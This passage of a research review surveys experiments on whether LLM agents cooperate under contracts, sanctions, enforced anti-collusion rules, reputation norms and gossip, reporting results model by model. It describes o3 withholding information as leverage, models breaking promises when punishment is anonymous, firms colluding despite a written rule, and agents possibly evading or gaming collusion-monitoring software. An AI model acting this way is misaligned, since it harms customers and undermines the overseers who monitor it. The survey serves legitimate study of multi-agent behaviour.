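The main objection to *CoopEval* is that its prompt told every agent to maximise its total points. In the terms of the earlier token game, this amounts to asking each agent to act as if w, the weight it gives to other players' income, were zero. A model that follows instructions should then defect in a single dilemma, even if it would have cooperated without that instruction. The 7% baseline is therefore weak evidence about whether the models are disposed to cooperate.

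Two of the same models behaved very differently in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), where groups of five copies of a model played a 20-round public goods game without communication or punishment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed something in every round and GPT-4o in 99.7% of rounds, and both gave about half of their tokens on average. In *CoopEval*'s single-round version, Claude contributed nothing. The games differed in wording, length and group size, and only the 20-round game allowed partial contributions, so the instruction is only one possible cause.

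Models can also differ far more from each other than they did in *CoopEval*. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave 25 models the same ten-round prisoner's dilemma and found cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%. The paper's sample prompt gives the payoffs and the history and asks for a choice, without telling the model what to aim for. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model either cooperated far more in the prisoner's dilemma than people usually do or did not cooperate at all.

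Tewolde and colleagues chose the selfish instruction deliberately, because a game is a dilemma only if the points represent everything a player cares about, and because a platform cannot rely on every user to deploy an agent with a prosocial prompt. The instruction was the same under every rule, so it cannot explain the rise from 7% to 80%. It probably does make the rise larger, because a mechanism can add less cooperation when agents already cooperate without it. The experiment shows how much rules can change the behaviour of models that are trying to earn points, but not how much rules matter in general.

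### How far the ranking can be trusted

Tewolde cautions that the study compared particular versions of each mechanism. The contract and mediation versions included a round of proposals and voting, while the reputation versions gave agents no way to agree on what counts as bad behaviour. Different designs could change how the mechanisms rank.

The comparison also leaves out the cost of running each mechanism. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) criticises comparisons of this kind for largely omitting such financial costs. An enforceable contract needs someone to check what each party did and move the money. If this cost each player more than the contract added to their earnings, they would be better off without the contract, even though they would cooperate less.

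Contracts may also be harder to negotiate outside these simple games. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that self-interested agents did poorly in a bargaining task when the parties had unequal positions. Similarly, most models had difficulty writing a good contract in the trust game, the only one of the four dilemmas with unequal roles.

A rule can change behaviour without giving agents a good reason to change. A follow-up paper, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), tested how agents behave when told how similar they are to the other player. Similarity can be a reason to cooperate, because if two players tend to make the same choice, each can expect the other to match its cooperation. Tewolde reports that cooperation generally rose with the similarity score, but that it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful test or was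 arbitrary. Anyone able to invent a high score could therefore exploit this kind of cooperation.

### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) runs a very different test, with neither a selfish instruction nor a penalty for cooperating. Ten copies of a model worked in a simulated company and were told to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue. Each agent had two tasks at a time, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents lost nothing by sending a piece, and they kept a copy. This is not a social dilemma, because no agent gains by refusing to help.

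A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting every finished task. The eight models each completed between 6% and 79% of that number. OpenAI's o3 completed 17%, while the less capable o3-mini completed 50%.

A poor result could mean that agents were unwilling to share or that they were bad at the job. To separate the two, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. They also tested two changes to the original set-up: a bonus of $1,000 for each piece of information shared, a tenth of the value of a task, and a short procedure that told agents to request what they needed, send what others asked for and submit tasks promptly. The first three columns of figures are percentages of the program's 204 tasks, and the last two show the change from the model's unaided result.

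| Model | Unaided | Program answers all requests | Program makes all requests | With sharing bonus | With procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 95% | 15% | +191% | +83% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 95% | 19% | +75% | +99% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 92% | 17% | +20% | +25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 76% | 71% | +47% | +78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 80% | 91% | −5% | +6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 89% | 99% | +1% | +2% |

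The evidence of withholding is strongest for o3. It performed almost perfectly when the program answered its requests, but completed very little when it had to answer other agents' requests. It mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage in about 39% of its private notes, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Yadav and colleagues place o3-mini in the same group, but the evidence is weaker because, unaided, o3-mini answered 95% of requests and hardly ever mentioned withholding in its notes. Its performance fell sharply when the program made the requests, perhaps because it could not cope with so many of them.

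The bonus almost tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, and had no clear effect on Claude or Gemini. Gemini could have gained at most 27%, so it had less room to improve. The bonus gave even a selfish agent a reason to share, but it may also have reminded agents that sharing was part of the job, much as small fines may draw people's attention to misbehaviour.

The procedure doubled GPT-5-mini's output without changing any payoffs. Yadav and colleagues think it helps models that struggle to carry out the work. That explanation fits GPT-5-mini poorly, because the model already reached 95% when it only had to make requests and submit tasks. The procedure also told agents to send information, so it may have changed how GPT-5-mini interpreted the instruction to cooperate.

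A further change hid public messages, the other agents' revenues and each agent's own earlier notes. With this change, GPT-5-mini completed 49% more tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer, although Claude's decrease could be due to chance.

### The same traders under five market rules

Rules can also change what a group achieves without changing what its members want or how they behave. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, studied this in a small market with four buyers and four sellers. Each was an AI agent that could trade once per period. The buyers valued the good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible combined gain was 120, from three trades with gains of 70, 45 and 5. Only the trading rules changed, and each model played ten markets of five periods under each rule. The table gives the percentage of the maximum gain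 that the traders achieved.

| Market rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market: sealed bids, matched centrally | 98% | 92% | 64% | 100% | 89% |
| Double auction: traders arrive in turn and accept or post offers | 89% | 80% | 81% | 35% | 72% |
| Sellers post prices, buyers choose | 75% | 68% | 55% | 68% | 67% |
| Buyers post prices, sellers choose | 86% | 68% | 51% | 60% | 66% |
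| Bargaining in random pairs | 57% | 54% | 33% | 81% | 56% |

The averages for the five rules differ by up to 32 percentage points. Averaged over the rules, GPT-5 achieved 81% of the gain and Claude 57%, so the choice of model mattered somewhat less than the choice of rule. Every trade benefits both sides, so the experiment measures how efficiently agents trade, not whether they make sacrifices for the group. The results are evidence that outcomes depend on institutions, but only indirect evidence about cooperation.

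Some of the gap between the call market and bargaining would appear even if all traders were honest. In the call market, traders who bid their true values and costs would achieve the maximum gain of 120. In random pairs, each buyer has a one in four chance of meeting each seller, so the expected total is the sum of the gains from all 16 possible pairings divided by four. That is about 101, or 84% of the maximum. The rules alone account for about 16 of the 32 percentage points between the two settings. The other half came from the agents, who lost more by holding out for a better price when they bargained in pairs.

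By this measure, Gemini came close to the result for honest traders in bargaining (81%) and matched it in the call market (100%). In the double auction, it achieved only 35%, the lowest score of the four. Claude did much better in the double auction than under any other rule. Chupilkin concludes that researchers should compare pairs of model and institution, because testing a model under one rule can be misleading.

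## Do sanctions make AI agents cooperate?

In *CoopEval*, software enforced every contract the models signed. Peer punishment instead requires players to notice free-riders and give up tokens to penalise them. In Herrmann and colleagues' experiments, allowing this nearly doubled contributions in Boston but did not change them in Muscat. Peer punishment could also fail among AI agents if they never use it or punish the wrong players.

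### Choosing a group with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let AI agents choose their own institution. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model joined one of two groups and decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to that group's project. The software multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally among the group's members. In one group, members could then spend up to 20 more tokens punishing or rewarding each other. Each token spent took three from a punished member or gave one to a rewarded member. The other group allowed no punishments or rewards. The agents could not talk, their labels changed every round, and their prompt included no goal.

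If all seven players join the same group, a contributed token returns about 0.23 tokens to its contributor, so a player gains 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20. The other six can cancel that gain by spending one token each on punishment, which takes 18 from the free-rider. To make contributing worthwhile through rewards, they would have to give the contributor 16 tokens. Punishment therefore takes fewer of their tokens, but it destroys tokens, while a reward only transfers them.

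The researchers sorted the models' behaviour into four patterns.

| Player | Pattern | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Increasingly cooperative | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | Increasingly cooperative | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Increasingly cooperative | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | Increasingly cooperative | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
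| o3-mini, high reasoning | Unstable | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | No change | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | No change | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | Unstable | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | Increasingly defecting | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |
| People | – | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final rounds | 1.66 |

The unstable models swung between cooperating and defecting, and the "no change" models contributed a fixed amount, such as 10 tokens, whatever the others did. o1-mini's contributions fell to nothing as its copies left the sanctioning group. In the group without sanctions, it wrote that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". All four cooperative models answer directly, while the other five entries are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

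The human figures come from a similar 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. People also moved to the sanctioning group and contributed nearly everything, but they gave about five punishments for every three rewards. Every model rewarded more than it punished. Llama matched people's contributions while hardly punishing anyone.

These results do not show that sanctions made the models cooperate, because the agents chose their own groups. Whatever led a model to contribute may also have led it to prefer the group with sanctions. Models that chose sanctions more often did not always contribute more, however. GPT-4o mini contributed almost 15 tokens on average although it often chose the group without sanctions, while o3-mini on medium reasoning always chose sanctions but contributed only 11. Assigning agents to groups at random would have been a better test of the effect of sanctions.

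The differences between models are better supported, at least for those with five runs each. Llama and o1-mini kept their patterns when the researchers changed the game's numbers or retold it as a story. However, o1-preview and o3-mini on high reasoning had only one run each, and all the data date from early 2025. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of this game on later models. Newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, have been tested with sanctions in other games, where reasoning has not always made cooperation worse.

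### Peer punishment among Qwen models

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran Herrmann and colleagues' experiment on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, Alibaba's open-weight model family. Groups of four copies of the same model played the token game for ten rounds, with or without deduction points, and with the same payoffs as the students. Unlike the agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, these could not choose their institution, so comparing the two versions measures the effect of allowing deductions.

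In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. It slightly lowered the contributions of every Qwen model. The last two columns of the table show how much more punishment players received for each extra token they contributed. A positive number means that high contributors received more punishment than low contributors.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Final round, no punishment | Final round, with punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token, all rounds | Extra punishment per token, round 1 |
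|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Part of the contrast with people comes from the game without punishment. In that game, people's contributions fall steeply over ten rounds, and adding punishment prevents much of the fall. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, so there was no decline to prevent. Still, the largest model kept 12 of its 20 tokens in the final round, so it had plenty of room to contribute more.

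The 12-token benchmark makes the models look more unusual than they are. Peer punishment also failed to raise contributions in some of the cities Herrmann and colleagues studied, such as Athens and Riyadh, and Qwen 2.5 resembles those populations in this respect.

Sanctions seem to fail for a different reason with the models than with humans. Human players often punish contributors in revenge, but the models' punishment in one round was almost unrelated to the punishment they had received in the round before. The models with 1.5 and 14 billion weights already punished high contributors in round one, before anyone had punished them. Only the largest model punished low contributors more than high contributors over the whole game, and even then contributions did not rise.

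To test whether the word "punishment" itself reduced cooperation, Teo also called the same penalty a deduction, a fee or points. No word consistently raised or lowered contributions across model sizes, and Teo concludes that the penalty's cost, not its name, reduced cooperation. The results support this conclusion less strongly than Teo suggests. Depending on the wording, the 14-billion-parameter model's final contribution ranged from 5.9 to 10.7 tokens, a larger difference than any effect of punishment in the table. When the penalty was called a fee, the 7-billion-parameter model contributed 16.0 tokens, slightly more than without any penalty.

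A software fault may also have made some sanctions weaker than the agents intended. When the program that read the models' answers could not extract a number, it recorded that the agent had punished nobody. Teo describes the results on who received punishment as secondary and in need of replication. The study is a working draft on one older model family, and the largest version is far smaller than current leading models. It is good evidence that a punishment rule can fail among AI agents, but not that such rules usually fail.

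### A written rule and an enforced one

With an outside enforcer, agents don't need to punish each other. *Institutional AI* describes an experiment with such an enforcer, in which good behaviour means not cooperating with a rival. Two firms, each run by an AI agent, sell the same two products and choose how much of each to make. Prices fall as output rises, so both firms can profit by dividing the market, with each making mainly one product, but their customers then pay more.

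The experiment is modelled on earlier work by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which two firms can each make two products. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total output of that product. One firm can make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm has the opposite costs. If they compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, the price is 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If they collude by each making only its cheaper product, each produces 60 units, sells them at 70 and earns 1,800. Collusion is worth about 356 a round to each firm.

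*Institutional AI* gives a condition for deterring it:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ gain from colluding

The lowest fine in the experiment was 35% of a round's profit, or 630 on a profit of 1,800. It would deter a selfish firm if the chance of paying it were at least 56% a round. The next-lowest fine, 75% of profit, would deter the firm if that chance were at least 26%.

The researchers compared three regimes. In the first, there was no governance and agents pursued profit. In the second, the prompt also contained a rule against collusion, but nobody enforced it. In the third, software checked public market data for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. It first warned firms, then fined them, and finally suspended them from the market. Firms could earn relief from fines by competing again. The software recorded every action in a log that nobody could alter.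 Each regime had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Outcome | No governance | Written rule only | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Firms' total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

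The enforced rule lowered the average score by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no governance, and by 1.21 compared with the written rule alone. Researchers usually call an effect above 0.8 large. The written rule alone lowered the score by less than 0.1 standard deviations.

That small average conceals different reactions to the written rule, as the scores for each pairing show.

| Firms run by | No governance | Written rule only | Enforced rule |
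|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast (both) | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini (both) | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (both) | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Collusion fell when two Grok agents read the written rule and rose when two GPT-5 Mini agents did, though with 15 runs each, chance could explain part of this. An operator who relies on a written rule therefore needs to know how each model responds to it. Enforcing the rule reduced collusion in all six pairings, though by different amounts.

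The likely reason is that a written rule leaves collusion as profitable as before. The prompt asked the agents to make a profit but prohibited collusion, and most of them continued to collude. People sometimes treat even a small fine as a sign that an act is wrong, as Stagnaro and colleagues' players may have done. But telling the agents in the Cournot market (the economists' name for this kind of competition) that collusion was wrong made little difference without a penalty.

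However, the enforced regime gave firms feedback as well as penalties. Every round, they received a notice with their current status and advice on how to recover, whereas the written rule never changed. The agents may have responded partly to this feedback, and a fourth regime with the notices but no fines would have shown how much.

The threat of a fine was not enough by itself, either. The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. The first penalty took effect around the fifth round on average. Many agents seem to have changed course only after the software caught them, so an operator would have to keep monitoring them.

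The software also looked for much the same market patterns that the researchers used to score collusion. Firms could learn to stay just under its limits, or collude in a way that neither the software nor the score detects. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that agents might game fixed limits. The researchers used fresh runs for the final results, but they chose the fines after trial runs in the same market, so the same fines might work less well elsewhere.

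The size of a penalty may matter as much as whether anyone enforces it. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents followed assigned strategies, one of which was to defect until punished. That strategy took over when the model chose the penalties itself, and disappeared when the researchers set high ones. Because the strategies were assigned, this result shows more about how large penalties affect a population of agents with known strategies than about how a model behaves without an assigned strategy.

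### Managers with the power to punish

Enforcement can also be one agent's job. Seyedin and colleagues added a manager to their five-player public goods game. The manager saw what each player contributed, while the others saw only the total. Each round, it could spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target, and each token spent on reward gave three to its recipient. In some groups the manager kept the job for the whole game, in some it faced an election every five rounds, and in others the job rotated.

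Without a manager, Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of rounds and Qwen Plus never contributed. With a manager, Grok contributed in every round and Qwen in 56% to 76% of rounds, depending on the type of manager. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that enforcement gets defectors to cooperate. But only the groups with managers could send messages. Another of their experiments allowed messages without a manager, and its results change how this comparison should be interpreted.

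| Model | No manager, no messages | No manager, with messages | Manager and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 16% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 62% | 56–76% |

Messages alone account for nearly all of Grok's improvement and most of Qwen's. The percentages count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so a player who gives one token out of 20 counts the same as one who gives all 20. They are also not very precise. Each version had only five runs, and five copies of Gemini, with no manager and no messages, cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment and 55.5% in another.

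Groups that mixed different models give better evidence of the manager's effect, because their agents could send messages both with and without a manager. There were six groups, each leaving out one of the six models. With an elected manager, every group cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without one, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five groups that included Qwen, but by only half a point in the group that did not. In groups with both Qwen and Grok, those two models drifted towards contributing nothing by the final round. A manager's powers therefore made a difference mainly in groups with members inclined to free-ride. Even a group with one free-rider did not always need a manager, since four Claude agents and one Qwen agent cooperated 99.5% of the time without one.

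The researchers also put a permanent manager running one model in charge of four workers running another. Claude and Grok workers contributed something in every round under any manager, and Qwen workers did so 91% to 95% of the time under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o. Seyedin and colleagues infer that cooperation depends on the workers' model and not the manager's, but their own figures show that the manager's model matters too. Qwen workers cooperated more under these managers than all-Qwen groups did, and Claude workers gave about 20 tokens under a Claude or Grok manager but only 10 under a Qwen manager.

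Elections did little to improve enforcement. Single-model groups kept their first manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 4 of 48. Challengers usually split the opposing vote, so the manager could win without a majority. Permanent managers got more cooperation than elected ones.

Hiding who imposed a punishment may make agents less honest. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke none of their promises about contributions when everyone could see the manager's decisions, but broke between 2% and 4.3% of them when punishment was anonymous. Qwen broke about 21% of its promises in both cases. The increases are small and the experiment had few runs, but they are a reason to keep sanctions public.

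### Agents that make their own laws

Sanctions may work better if the agents subject to them can change them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tests this with five agents that share a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven fish a round and starves if its catch and savings cannot cover them. The fish left after each harvest double, up to the lake's capacity. With a capacity of 100, the agents can take 50 fish every round without running the lake down, and they need only 35. When the capacity falls to 56, the lake can supply only 28 a round, enough for four agents.

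Some groups could talk but not make laws. In others, agents wrote laws as short computer programs that could limit catches, impose penalties, share savings or remove a member. Software checked each proposal, and if a majority voted for it, the law ran automatically in every later round, so nobody had to pay to punish an offender. Eight models played five games under each condition. The table gives the share of games in which the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved.

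| Lake's capacity | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 0% | 2.5% |

Lawmaking seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but after a correction for the number of comparisons, the difference could easily be due to chance. Five of the eight models did better with laws, and Mistral Small 4 did worse. The comparison also covers every kind of law, so it doesn't isolate the effect of penalties. Almost half of the proposals were catch limits, and about a third of these passed.

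Laws hardly helped when fish were scarce, partly because agents voted down most proposals to remove a member. Under the same rules, groups that started with a shared reserve of 100 units succeeded in 27.5% of games at the lowest capacity, although they still had to pass a law to distribute it.

Letting the models reason at length also raised success at the lowest capacity to 27.5%, whereas the reasoning models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* free-rode. This may be because a binding law restrains everyone at once, which gives an agent that reasons carefully about its own survival a reason to vote for it. In the public goods game, an agent could restrain only itself. The newer models may also be better at planning.

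Agents can agree on a norm without having it enforced automatically. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents in a similar fishery voted each round on a norm in ordinary language, such as how much to fish, and decided for themselves whom to punish. Groups that voted lasted 27 rounds on average, while groups that could punish but could neither vote nor learn from their most successful members lasted 16. A shared norm may help agents work out whom to punish, which the Qwen models in Teo's experiment seemed not to know. The effect varied by model, however. Voting groups lasted about 17 rounds with GPT-4o and about 32 with the other two models.

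### What happens when the sanction ends

No published experiment appears to have removed a sanction from LLM agents midway and measured whether they kept cooperating. Gupta and colleagues ran this test only on simple simulated agents that follow fixed formulas. When the researchers switched off punishment in round 15, cooperation collapsed and the agents used up the fish faster. These agents copy whichever strategy earns the most, so the result follows largely from their design.

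Two experiments with language models removed an influence other than a sanction, and they differed in whether the agents' behaviour lasted. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), agents cooperated more in groups that included exemplary cooperators, but most of the improvement did not carry over to a later test round. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) withdrew a reward that had led pairs of agents to break a rule, and most kept breaking it.

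Researchers could conveniently run the missing experiment in the Cournot market. They could stop the fines halfway through, leave the firms' memories intact and measure how soon the firms divide the market again.

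## Does cooperation survive a change in reputation systems or group norms?

A fine immediately lowers the payoff from free-riding. Reputation and norms depend on what others know and think about an agent, and a platform can change them without changing any payoff. For example, it might stop publishing ratings or admit new agents that judge behaviour differently.

### When helping a stranger pays

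People often help strangers who can never repay them. One explanation is indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that indirect reciprocity relies on a group's collective memory, unlike direct reciprocity, which relies on what each person remembers about a partner.

Researchers usually study it with the donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Suppose that everyone helps unless they know the recipient to be a defector, and let q be the chance that they know a given player's record. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives the payoffs for this case. A player who helps once and receives help once earns b − c. A player who never helps receives b only from people who don't know its record,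 and so earns (1 − q) × b on average. Helping pays when

b − c > (1 − q) × b, which simplifies to q > c/b

Suppose a helper gives up 1 point and the recipient gains 5. Helping then earns more than defecting only if the chance that others know an agent's record is above 20%. A helper earns 4 points whatever the chance, while a defector earns 2.5 if it is 50% and 4.5 if it is 10%. A platform that hides its records could therefore end cooperation among self-interested agents even though the agents have not changed.

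Helping also depends on how many others follow the same rule, because helpers lose money on defectors they fail to recognise. With the same costs and a 50% chance of knowing another player's record, helpers earn more than defectors only if they make up more than a quarter of the population.

### Who deserves a good reputation

A group also needs a rule for deciding whose record is good. Under image scoring, helping is good and refusing is bad, whoever the recipient is. This rule is simple, but a person who refuses to help a cheat gets the same bad mark as the cheat.

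Stern judging avoids that problem. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) define it in *Stern-Judging* as a norm under which helping people with good reputations, or refusing to help people with bad ones, earns a good reputation, and doing the reverse earns a bad one. They simulated 64 tribes with competing norms, and stern judging came to dominate, while image scoring did considerably worse. However, a single observer judged each act, and the rest of the tribe accepted the verdict.

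Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, looked for such norms in 21 language models. They wrote 43,200 short descriptions of one person helping another or refusing to, told each model what it already thought of the recipient, and asked whether the person who acted was good or bad. When the recipient was good, nearly all the models approved of helping and disapproved of refusing. When the recipient was bad, the models disagreed, mainly about refusals. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

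The researchers then simulated 100 players who accepted one model's judgements. Each player always helped, never helped or helped only people with a good reputation, and players tended to copy strategies that earned more. No language model decided whether to help anyone, so the results show how a model's judgements could affect cooperation among others, not how cooperative the model is.

The table shows how often simulated players helped under four norms when everyone had the same opinion of each player and the recipient gained five times what the helper gave up. Under all four norms, helping a good recipient counts as good and refusing to help one counts as bad.

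| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Most of the models' norms fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer versions were usually closer to simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B's norm produced the most cooperation.

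### Why the best public norm failed in private

The ranking reversed when players formed their own opinions and did not share them. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm fell almost to zero, the lowest level among the models that Pires and colleagues compared. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which is close to image scoring, had produced only moderate cooperation when reputations were public, but cooperation under it held up much better when opinions were private.

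Stern judging fails when people judge reputations privately, because a disagreement about one person spreads to others. Suppose Ann thinks Carl is good, Bea thinks he is bad, and Dan helps him. Under stern judging, Ann decides that Dan is good and Bea decides that he is bad. If Dan had refused, Ann would have thought him bad and Bea would have thought him good. When Eve later helps Dan, Ann and Bea disagree about her as well. Under image scoring, both think Dan is good because he helped, so they still disagree only about Carl. Under simple standing, the disagreement spreads to Dan only if he refuses to help Carl.

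Even rare mistakes are enough to start this process. Suppose everyone agrees at the start and each observer gets one verdict in 100 wrong, as in the simulation. Under image scoring, two observers will disagree about roughly 2% of people, however long they play. Under stern judging, each verdict depends on an earlier one, so the observers will disagree about 17% of the time after a chain of ten verdicts and about 43% after fifty. The rate approaches 50%, which is what they would get by tossing coins. As it nears that limit, a good reputation becomes almost useless as a guide to how someone has behaved, and earning one is no longer a good enough reason to help.

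Using the same model everywhere may not prevent such disagreements. Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts varied with people's names and the wording of the description, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's hardly varied. Two copies of Llama that read different accounts of the same event could reach opposite conclusions.

Prompts can also change a model's norm. Models told to maximise cooperation moved towards image scoring, which does best when reputations are private but not when they are public. Asking models to imagine being the donor moved Phi-4 towards simple standing and Llama 3.1 8B towards shunning. An operator who wants a particular norm therefore needs to test the instruction on the model that will apply it.

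### Gossip among AI agents

Agents without a central record can still tell each other what happened. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested this with ALIGN, a system in which the recipient in a donation game sends the whole group a message about the donor. The message can be false, and it can range from praise to criticism. No pair meets twice, so donors cannot expect direct repayment. The prompt told each agent to pursue its own long-term gain.

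Agents alternated between giving and receiving. A donor who helps pays c now and can expect b in the next round, so if γ is the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one, helping can pay when

γ × b ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b

The table shows how often agents helped in an open-ended game, for seven of the eight models. The helper lost 1 and the recipient gained 5, so the threshold was 0.2. The weight on the next round was 0.99 in the version without gossip.

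| Model | No gossip | Gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.5 | Gossip, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 97% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 36% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 65% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% | 90% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 62% | 50% |

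Gossip raised cooperation in every model but did not make the models equally reliable. With gossip and a weight of 0.99, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini both helped almost every time. When the weight fell below the threshold, o4-mini stopped helping and GPT-4o mini continued, a difference nobody could have predicted from their behaviour at 0.99.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* had linked reasoning with free-riding. Here, DeepSeek-V3.1 helped slightly more often when reasoning than when not at a weight of 0.99, but somewhat less often at 0.5, where helping could still be worthwhile. At 0.1, below the threshold for helping to be worthwhile, it never helped when reasoning but helped 27% of the time when not. In games with a known last round, where theory predicts that selfish players will never help, the reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, while some of the non-reasoning models kept cooperating.

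Each setting had only five runs, with four decisions per donor in each run. Some averages are therefore uncertain, especially Qwen's 69%, which has a standard error of 24 percentage points.

Cooperation also depended on what the agents could say. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless they told the agents which digit meant good. Even then, several models cooperated less than they had with full messages. The lack of a shared standard may also help explain why reputation was the weakest type of mechanism in *CoopEval*.

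Gossip still worked when some of it was dishonest. The researchers added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two because they checked the gossip against their own experience.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, in which agents could gossip and cut ties with partners they distrusted. In all three scenarios, cooperation collapsed without the reputation system and held with it. The agents preferred sharing praise to complaints, which could be a weakness in other settings. If agents don't report defectors, others are less likely to know who has defected, and agents have less incentive to help.

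Reputation systems also depend on agents acting to protect their own reputations. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play single-round prisoner's dilemmas, telling them either that future opponents would see their choice or that it was anonymous. Cooperation was higher when the choice was public, by 12 percentage points among the three reasoning models and by 4 among the other two. The partner's reputation had a much larger effect. The reasoning models' cooperation rate was 53 points higher with well-regarded partners than with poorly regarded ones, and the other models' rate was 37 points higher.

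Anonymity therefore reduced cooperation much less in this experiment than the absence of gossip did in ALIGN. The two experiments used different models and games, and ALIGN prompted its agents to be self-interested, which probably removed much of the cooperation that does not depend on reputation. The anonymous games still gave some evidence of opportunism, because the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with the best possible score than against those one point below.

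### When agents can change identity

Törnberg is concerned that operators can copy, replace or rename agents, and each of these creates a different problem. A renamed agent leaves any bad record behind. If an operator replaces the model but keeps the name, customers will trust a new agent because of what the old one did. An operator with many copies of an agent can have them praise each other.

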